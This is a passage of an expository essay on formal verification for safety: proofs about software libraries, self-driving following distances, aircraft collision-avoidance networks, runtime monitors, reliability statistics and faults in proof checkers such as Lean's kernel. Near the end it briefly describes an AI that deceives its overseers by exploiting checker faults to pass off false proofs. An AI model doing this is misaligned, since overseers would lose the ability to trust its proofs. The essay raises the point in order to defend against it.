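Later work applied the method to networks that add numbers as on a clock face and to networks that combine reorderings of five objects. In the second task, the explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. These are still toy problems with exact definitions of the right answer. The results support Dougherty's doubts about proofs for large networks, though they suggest that better explanations would reduce the computation such proofs need.

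### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Gross and Agrawal also worked on a much larger set of proofs about ordinary software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs libraries on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes, a method called fuzzing. As Murray and van Oorschot had noted, fuzzing protects users only if the software never enters a state that the tests didn't reach, which is very unlikely for any sizeable program. Claude replaced the random inputs with a proof about all inputs up to a certain size.

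According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has about 160 million digits. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude found and fixed hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem covers only the corrected version.

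Each theorem has narrow limits:

- It covers the library as the test program uses it. Another application may call the same functions in a different order.
- It rules out crashes but not wrong answers. A decompression program that always returned an empty file could pass.
- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most personal computers and servers use x86 or ARM.
- It assumes a single thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory, no code loaded from elsewhere at run time, and hardware and a Linux system that behave as modelled.

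*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof, written by AI models with expert guidance, that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Like Claude's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

In two further cases, Claude proved that software does what it should, not just that it doesn't crash. One proof shows that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. The other shows that a new interpreter for part of the programming language Python follows a formal description of how Python behaves. A proof could not establish that this description matches the standard version of Python, so the team ran both on 1.7 million random programs. The results were the same in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

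### When proofs are cheaper than their assumptions

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, so producing proofs for 123 libraries within weeks is a dramatic change, even though these proofs show only the absence of crashes, a much weaker property than full correctness. But the work of checking the assumptions limits how far the total can fall. Suppose that a proof takes 20 years of work and checking its assumptions takes two. If the proof required no work, the total would fall from 22 years to two, and further improvements in proving could not reduce it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models are already the bottleneck.

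Some assumptions take less work per proof to check because many proofs share them. All 239 theorems rely on a model of the same processor family and operating system, so careful tests of that model would support every theorem, but an error in it could undermine them all. Specifications are harder to share because each program has its own purpose. Anthropic largely avoided the work of specifying each program by using tests that people had already written, which is also why most of the theorems cover only crashes.

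If proofs take less work, developers can also prove some of what they would otherwise assume. For example, a proof about the compiled program removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct. The conditions attached to a proof can also become less restrictive. Murray and van Oorschot warned that changing one line of code can invalidate large parts of a proof. If a new proof takes a day instead of a year, developers can verify every new version, and users of seL4 who need interrupts can ask for a theorem that allows them.

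A failed attempt at a proof is useful too, because it often points to a fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find errors in a program's logic. In one of the two best, the model attempted an informal proof that the program was correct and investigated wherever the argument broke down.

None of this makes it easier to find out how often memory bits flip, or whether a factory built a chip as designed. Even so, proofs that are easy to produce are worth having for the software around an AI. They could show that no input can crash the program that runs a neural network or overwrite the network's weights, which would block a common way for attackers to take over a system. But they wouldn't show that the network gives safe advice.

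## Whether a system's surroundings can be modelled and monitored well enough

Proofs about code and circuits describe things that engineers built and can inspect, but a proof that a system is safe in the physical world must also account for things they did not design, such as ice on a road, other drivers or an aircraft on a crossing course. Two controllers show how far proofs can account for such surroundings. One keeps a car a safe distance behind the car in front, and the other tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

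### A proved following distance

Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced the rules, argues that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed never to be in an accident. On a motorway, a car can have others close on every side, and if one of them swerves, it may have nowhere to go. A car could avoid such situations only by staying parked. RSS instead turns the legal duty of care into formulas meant to prevent all accidents if everybody follows them.

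Each rule pairs a condition the car can check now with a response, such as braking, that is provably safe if started while the condition holds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, explains that this turns a question about the future into one about the present. It adds that ensuring future safety requires assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

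For a car that follows another, the condition is a minimum gap. In the worst case, the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, is still accelerating at a. It reacts after t seconds and then brakes at b_min or more. To avoid a crash, the gap at the start has to be at least

v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

As with the simple brake, the rear car needs room to react and then to brake, but here it accelerates while reacting. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the rear car can use that stretch of road too.

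Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (b_max). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during its 0.5 s reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s² (b_min). The minimum safe gap is then 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 m. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 119.2 m. If it keeps only 79.1 m because its designers assumed 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary front car at 15.5 m/s.

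*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that cars obeying the RSS distance rule do not run into the car ahead. It uses KeYmaera X, a newer version of the prover used for the ground robot. The proof also applies to Python code derived from the model, which can be used to check whether cars in a simulator move as the model allows. But a simulator is built on its own assumptions about brakes and roads, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements of real cars.

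### What the formula needs to know

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), from a project that Intel funded, confirmed the formula for common situations but found a case that the original analysis had not covered. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of −37 m, which allows the rear car to drive right up to the front car's bumper. But the front car slows down first, so the rear car gains 1.9 m on it before its stronger braking starts to widen the gap again. The formula misses the resulting crash because it compares only where the two cars would stop, and the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover such crashes.

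An extended formula can fix that problem, but finding a value for b_min is harder, because the braking rate depends on much more than the car. On a downhill slope of angle θ, a car can brake at no more than g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ), where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.41, typical of packed snow, the limit is 4 m/s² on level ground and 3 m/s² on a slope of one in ten. If the front car has already reached bare, level road, the slope alone accounts for the difference between 79.1 and 119.2 m.

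Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. Suppose the tyres can provide 5 m/s² in total. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 300 m takes 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which leaves 4 m/s² for braking, since 3² + 4² = 5². Hot brakes, puddles and worn tyres reduce the figure further. Koopman and colleagues point out that knowing the average condition of the road is not enough. The front car may brake in a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

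The front car's hardest braking, b_max, is uncertain too. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and a boulder that falls onto the road can stop it faster than any brakes.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s under a range of conditions. These are their results for a front car that can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) or more:

| Braking the rear car can count on | Gap needed (m) |
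|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g | 727 |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 370 |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 132 |
| 0.4–0.5 g | 102 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 84 |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 72 |
| 1 g or more | 49 |

Always assuming the worst row would be as impractical as assuming ice all year round. Koopman and colleagues also reject using a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, because that hides the uncertainty inside the proof.

One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as a dry, fairly flat motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and prove a safe gap for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. It would choose partly on prior expectations. For example, it would treat a bridge as probably icy in near-freezing weather before detecting any ice, and it would slow down if a ball rolled into the street, since a child might run after it.

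This division of labour makes sense because a proof cannot establish what the weather is. It also lets engineers test each region on a real road. But if a car mistakes an icy bridge for a wet one, it relies on a proof that holds only for wet roads, and the chance of that mistake limits how safe the whole system can be. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between regions to later work.

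### Agreeing on what is foreseeable

If each carmaker makes its own assumptions about how other road users behave, two cars can both be "proved safe" even if those assumptions differ greatly. The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For each of several driving situations, it lists the quantities a safety model must assume a limit for, such as how hard the car in front brakes or how fast a pedestrian moves. The limits must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

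A presentation by IEEE (2022) gives the only two regulatory precedents IEEE knew of. Germany lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule on automatic lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. In the example above, using the German figure for b_max instead of 8 m/s² increases the gap from 79.1 m to 90.4 m.

The same presentation shows that such limits are hard to choose. A review of 30 technical documents found maximum pedestrian speeds ranging from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running, about as fast as the best sprinters. A later IEEE document, 3321-2024, gives developers guidance on choosing and checking the values.

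The standard is valuable because it makes assumptions easier to compare and criticise, but it doesn't make them true. IEEE's working group states that errors of perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The word "reasonably" also excludes some possible but rare events, which a large enough fleet will eventually encounter.

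### Neural networks that steer aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs include the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The developers originally stored the instructions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

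*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive input unchanged (active) or turn a negative one into zero (inactive). The network is a linear formula for any fixed combination of active and inactive units, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The program searches for an input that would violate the property, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of the units.

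One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It held for all 42 networks checked. Another property failed, which revealed an input where the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Checking a third property on 41 networks took more than four days of computing. The program used rounded arithmetic, so the results were not fully rigorous.

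These theorems show that the network orders a turn, but not that the turn prevents a collision. It may come too late or go the wrong way. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, instant obedience, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Then they worked backwards from collisions:

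1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks had only a finite number of possible inputs.
2. They divided all possible collisions, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet (152 m) of each other at the same altitude, into about 1.27 million groups.
3. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those positions and kept the ones where the network gave the instruction that led to the collision.
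4. They repeated this second by second. If they ran out of earlier positions, no flight could end in that group of collisions. If they got back to a point where the aircraft were still out of the system's range, they had found a complete route to a collision.

They usually found such a route in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also led to the collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a fast intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

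Katz and colleagues proved statements about the networks' outputs and identified collision avoidance itself as a question for later work.

Testing would probably have missed many of these collisions. Developers had evaluated an earlier version of the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran repeated batches of 1.5 million random simulations under their own assumptions. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, they found on average one collision per 14 or so batches. Across 150 million such runs, no collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 105 m/s, but the backward search found one at 294 m/s.

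Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the protected aircraft flies at 305 to 366 m/s. The proof took 32 minutes and involved checking 3.7 million cases. But those speeds are around the speed of sound, which few unmanned aircraft reach. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. An engineer could fly the rounded version, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier, but it would steer slightly worse.

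Verifiers that check only the neural network have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks, some of which had originally taken days or never finished. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses ACAS Xu as one of six tests of a verifier that writes out proofs for a separate program to check, and of methods for shortening those proofs.

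Researchers have also continued to analyse networks together with the machines they control. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a cruise-control network that has to keep its distance from a car that brakes abruptly, a smaller problem related to RSS. The paper models motion in fixed time steps rather than continuously. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies aircraft systems that check a small table for an instruction before consulting the network. Designers can use this table to correct the network wherever it differs from the original large table. The system then reproduces the large table faithfully, but it is only as safe as that table, and proving it safe still requires assumptions about how both aircraft fly.

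### Checking the model during operation

A proof made in advance relies on a model that may stop being accurate at any moment. A runtime monitor checks, while the machine runs, whether observations still match the proof's assumptions. Knowing what to check is difficult. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving the check from the proved model through another proof, so engineers do not have to guess.

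Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. It has a capacity m and currently holds x. A controller sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains, and measures the level again after at most ε seconds. The tank can drain at no more than 1 litre per second, and the controller may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot fill up before the next measurement. ModelPlex then works as follows:

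1. Engineers prove that in every run of the model the level stays between 0 and m.
2. The theorem prover works out which pairs of measurements, one before and one after a control cycle, the model can explain. For the tank, with x⁺ as the new level and t as the time that has passed, the conditions are:
   - −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
   - x⁺ = x + f·t
   - x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0
   - 0 ≤ t ≤ ε
3. While the tank is in use, a computer puts the latest measurements into these conditions. If one of them fails, a proved fail-safe action takes over, such as closing the inlet.

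Suppose the tank holds 99 of its 100 litres and the controller measures it every 2 seconds. The controller may let in at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the level should be 99.8 litres after 2 seconds. A reading of 99.9 fails the test, because more water is coming in than the model predicts. The tank has not overflowed yet, so the controller can still close the inlet, whereas a monitor that checked only for overflow would react after the tank had overflowed.

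The monitor has to tolerate small measurement errors, or it would keep interrupting a system that is working properly. It also has to avoid the rounding errors that can make neural network verifiers give wrong results, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value.

Their main theorem concerns a series of measured states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. If the model has a safety proof, s₀ meets the proof's starting conditions, and each pair of consecutive states passes the monitor, then sₙ is safe. This holds because each pair that passes is a step the model allows, so the whole series is a run of the model, and the proof covers every run. The theorem also requires that whatever the model treats as fixed, such as the tank's capacity, stays fixed in reality.

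The theorem guarantees that the tank is safe now, but not that the next measurement will pass. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two more monitors. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. A prediction monitor checks whether the tank could become unsafe before the next measurement if the water deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. That amount is a physical assumption, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit.

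With monitoring, engineers no longer have to assume that the model is right, only that it won't be badly wrong within a single monitoring cycle. This is a real gain because it is much easier to test a valve for two seconds than to predict everything that may happen to it in ten years.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe when the monitor detects danger. In a simplex design, a sophisticated, unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a switch detects danger. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS as the switch. Any software, including a neural network, may drive as long as the gap is larger than the RSS minimum. When the gap falls below that minimum, the simple controller brakes, and it returns control once the gap exceeds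 the minimum by a comfortable margin.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a crash, and the RSS formula is meant to determine when that is. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that ModelPlex monitors check more than a traditional simplex switch, because they test the machine's physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions. They could detect both weak brakes and a program that drives recklessly.

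But a monitor may detect weak brakes too late for the fallback to keep the system safe. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves separate theorems about recovering from bad commands and from unexpected physics. Recovery from a bad command is certain because the monitor can replace it with a safe one before it takes effect. Unexpected physics shows up in measurements only after it has happened. The theorem for that case shows that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had started at the beginning of the cycle in which the physics departed from the model, which is earlier than the monitor can react.

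In the example of the car following at 79.1 m, the front car brakes hard, and the rear car does the same half a second later. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the rear car's speed should have dropped by 0.4 m/s, but it has dropped by only 0.3. The monitor correctly detects that the brakes are delivering 3 m/s² instead of 4. But the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, and it still hits the one in front at 15.5 m/s.

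The monitor could not have raised the alarm earlier, because a cruising car barely uses its grip, so its measurements look much the same on dry road and on ice. The proof depends on friction, which goes unmeasured until the car needs it. Koopman and colleagues suggest trying the brakes from time to time. That would reveal worn brakes but not a patch of ice further on.

Faulty sensors can make a broken assumption look like normal operation. Mitsch and Platzer's proofs allow for sensor errors up to a known limit. Suppose that one car is following another at the same speed when its distance sensor, which it also uses to work out the front car's speed, freezes at 80 m. If the front car brakes, the gap shrinks but the reading stays at 80 m. Each new reading fits a model in which the front car keeps its speed, so the monitor never reacts. A second sensor of a different type would probably expose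 the fault, provided that the two don't fail in the same way.

Some machines have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and Bak and Tran note that no turn is guaranteed to save it from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it. A car's attempt to stop can also fail. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that keeps a large gap behind the car ahead but slides down an icy hill into a valley. The car ahead has already slid through the valley and partway up the other side, and it slides back down and hits the following car at the bottom.

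### People and institutions

RSS and IEEE 2846 rely on very little psychology. The limits in the IEEE standard all concern movement, such as speed, acceleration and reaction time, and people and vehicles have physical limits regardless of what anyone is thinking. RSS also gives drivers duties instead of predicting what they will do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. If another driver breaks the rules and causes a crash, the self-driving car has still met its specification, which may settle who pays but does not prevent injuries to its passengers.

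An AI that gives advice, trades or negotiates affects people in ways that limits on movement do not capture. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model able to veto an AI's harmful actions has to cover the social and mental world as well as the physical one. He gives three reasons why this is much harder:

- Physicists know where their theories stop working. Newton's laws, for example, fail near the speed of light. The limits of a social theory are usually vague.
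- A good physical theory explains a great deal of data with a few assumptions. Social theories seldom state their assumptions so concisely, and researchers rarely test them systematically against large amounts of data.
- Most physical theories make predictions and can even calculate how uncertain these are. A theory of human behaviour would probably imply that people are unpredictable.

Worden's contrast is too sharp for large groups. A life insurer can predict fairly accurately how many of its customers will die next year without a theory of any individual customer. But such forecasts depend on people behaving as they did before, and an AI's actions may change what they do. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws the same distinction for machines. A model may learn from data that collisions are more common in poor visibility, and still not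 show how safety changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades. Similarly, modelling the effects of an AI that advises millions of people requires predicting how the advice will change what they do, and past data may contain no comparable case.

Conversation requires a model of the individual user too. Worden notes that people are often wrong about what others think of them, and an AI usually has little evidence about a user's state of mind. He has built a program that models the "common ground" of a conversation, the facts that both speakers take to be shared, such as who "he" refers to. He reports that one can prove that the speaker's and the listener's versions of these facts continue to match, but the theorem is about two simulated speakers. Applying it to a real user would mean assuming that the user has understood the AI and is telling it the truth, and somebody would have to check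 those assumptions.

He is more hopeful about models that represent their uncertainty by spreading probability over many possible reactions. But if a model rules out few of the ways people might react, it can be used to show that only a few useful actions are safe. The nondeterministic models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose have the same limitation.

Monitoring does not make up for a poor model of how people behave, even where measurement is easy. Suppose an AI advises a bank's customers, and its safety proof assumes they never withdraw more than 5% of deposits in a day. The bank can count withdrawals exactly, but by the time they exceed 5%, many customers are already frightened. Switching off the AI will not calm them, and news of the shutdown may frighten others.

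The bank would do better to cap withdrawals at 5% a day. The premise would then hold whatever customers believe, because the bank enforces it, although the cap would hurt people who urgently need their money. Institutions already use many such rules, including spending limits and waiting periods, and a proof can rely on them as long as somebody enforces them. These rules work for money and access because institutions control both. But nobody can control what readers believe after a chatbot misleads them, and a monitor that looks for the effects, for example in vaccination rates, may detect them only months later.

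## How much confidence a proof adds, and whether a capable AI would undermine it

Testing the finished system for a long time is enough for most products, and a developer might prefer it to a proof because any premise about roads, brakes or people can turn out to be false. But testing is not enough for machines that must almost never fail. NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), put the usual requirement for such machines at a failure probability of one in ten million to one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

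### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ is 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, since a worse system would probably have failed during the test. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the test has to last 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

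One of the two shortcuts Butler and Finelli examined is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. A program in their data failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The last bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

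The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independent failures would produce. For very reliable programs, testing whether the versions fail independently takes about as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

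The 3/n bound also holds only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Three billion hours of summer driving would provide very little evidence about safety on ice. Butler and Finelli note that engineers need even more testing if the failure rate changes over time.

Butler and Finelli add that engineers can't choose between formal verification and voting programs by experiment at such low failure rates, because the experiment would need the same impossible amount of testing. The choice has to rest on extrapolation or reasoning.

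### Adding up the doubts

A proof leaves some doubt too, and a short calculation puts a limit on it. Let G be the case in which every assumption holds and the proof is right. Harm can happen in G or outside it. The chance that G occurs and harm follows is at most the chance of harm given G. The chance of being outside G is at most the chance that an assumption fails plus the chance that the proof is wrong. So

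P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the assumptions hold and the proof is right) + P(an assumption fails) + P(the proof is wrong)

The three terms don't have to be independent. Suppose the proof makes the first term zero, the chance of a false assumption is one in a thousand, and the chance of an error in the proof is one in a million. The total is 0.001001. Making the proof a thousand times more reliable would lower the total only to 0.001000001, while halving the chance of a false assumption would nearly halve the total.

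The total is an upper limit, since many false assumptions do no harm. But it has to include every assumption, and ten assumptions that each have a one in a thousand chance of being false can add up to 1%.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point about catastrophic risks in 2010. If a scientific argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is usually much larger and accounts for most of the real uncertainty. When the argument is a proof that the risk is zero, allowing for possible flaws can only raise the estimate.

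Gwern quotes an example from the mathematician Richard Hamming. A physicist had asked Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. The arithmetic looked correct to Hamming, but he didn't know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, because nobody could do experiments at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

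The computer scientist John Rushby distinguishes two kinds of doubt about safety cases, the documents in which engineers argue that a system is safe. Logical doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are true. He proposes that machines remove as much of the logical doubt as possible, so that human reviewers can spend their time on the premises.

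### Possibly perfect systems

A one-in-a-thousand chance that a proof is wrong is very different from a failure rate of one in a thousand per hour. A system with that failure rate will almost certainly fail within a year. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system has any flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that it will never fail, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

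This makes a moderately reliable proof surprisingly useful when engineers combine it with tests. Suppose that they are 99.9% sure that a design and its assumptions contain no flaw, and the system then runs for n hours without failing. A flaw that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance of about λ·e^(−λn) of staying hidden for n hours and striking in the next one. This is small if λ is large, because the test would have revealed the flaw, and small if λ is tiny, because the flaw hardly ever strikes. The worst case is λ = 1/n, which gives about 0.37/n. The chance of a failure in the next hour is therefore at most about

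0.001 × 0.37/n

After a million hours, this is about 4 in 10 billion. A hundred cars driving continuously could complete those hours in 14 months, while testing alone would take billions of hours to support a comparable figure.

Over another million hours, the chance of a failure is at most about one in 4,000. Someone without a proof who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put it at one half. But this calculation holds only if the later hours are like the earlier ones and the engineers have good grounds for their 99.9%. If they have overlooked ice, and all the tests took place in summer, neither condition is met.

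Littlewood and Rushby applied the idea to a machine with two controllers. One is complicated and fails, say, one in every thousand times it has to act. The other is a simple, verified backup with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing any flaw. The machine fails only if both controllers do, and the chance of this is at most one in a million. The two chances can be multiplied because whether the backup is flawed doesn't depend on the occasion. The failure rates of two imperfect programs can't simply be multiplied, because both programs may fail on the same difficult input.

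The product applies only to flaws that the controllers don't share. If both rely on the same brakes, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the brakes are too weak adds to the product and brings the total back to about one in a thousand.

### How often proofs are wrong

Mathematicians' proofs often contain errors, though the theorems usually turn out to be true. Gwern reports an estimate by Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, that most new results in the papers under review were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a German collected edition. She could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

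This pattern of true theorems with faulty proofs is only slightly reassuring for safety, because mathematicians usually have good reasons to believe a statement before they try to prove it. An engineer trying to prove a new design safe may have no such reasons, and may be under pressure to finish.

A much larger check, in October 2026, covered the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite it in Lean, which took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

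Most of the errors that machine checking exposed were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), the most substantial was in a 1986 proof of a key component, which relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom supplied a new proof, and both the component and the full classification are true. Nevertheless, a serious mistake had survived for 40 years in one of the major achievements of modern mathematics.

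### Faults in proof checkers

Machine checking replaces the risk of human error with the risk of a fault in the checker. In Lean, every proof has to pass a part of the program called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker.

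De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that two unrelated faults let the false proof through. Lean's kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a fault elsewhere in Nanoda made it accept the part when it should have rejected it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their fault, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the false proof.

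Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that checkers should have fewer built-in rules, with everything else derived from them. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

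A false proof can also look checked even though the kernel never accepted it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's usual marks of approval beside it. The bug was in the code that extracts pieces of text, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Lean's developers responded to the faults by verifying a checker. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that nothing con-leche accepts can lead to a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory has none. It rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler and other software needed to run it. So the developers also produced a version in a second programming language and proved that it follows the same algorithm.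 To let a false proof through, a fault in the supporting software would now have to affect both versions.

One in a million seems a reasonable guess at the chance of error in a proof that was written without intent to deceive and that several current checkers accept, although nobody has measured it. An accidental mistake would get through only if every checker had a fault that let it pass, and the kernel faults that de Moura describes could be triggered only by unusual means that bypass Lean's normal input checks. The estimate doesn't apply to proofs from an AI that is trying to deceive its overseers, because such an AI would look for those unusual means. The false Collatz proof got past two checkers. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to accept proofs from untrusted AI therefore needs a checker that can withstand deliberate attack.

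### Does the formal statement say what people think?

Proof checkers confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false.

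Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. The post argues that the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, because a wrong entry would probably leave out a real group and make the theorem false.

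Safety specifications seldom have this protection. If someone writes the brake's specification to cover obstacles directly ahead but forgets those in a bend, the proof gets easier, so a successful proof is no evidence that the specification was right.

Using AI to translate written mathematics into formal language adds another source of mistakes. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations for fluid flow can break down, and found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. It concludes that a successful check may give no confidence in the written argument. This matters to mathematicians who want to know whether that argument works, but a safety engineer can do without it as long as the formal proof is valid and the formal statement is the intended one. The paper also found mistranslated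 statements, which would matter a great deal to the engineer.

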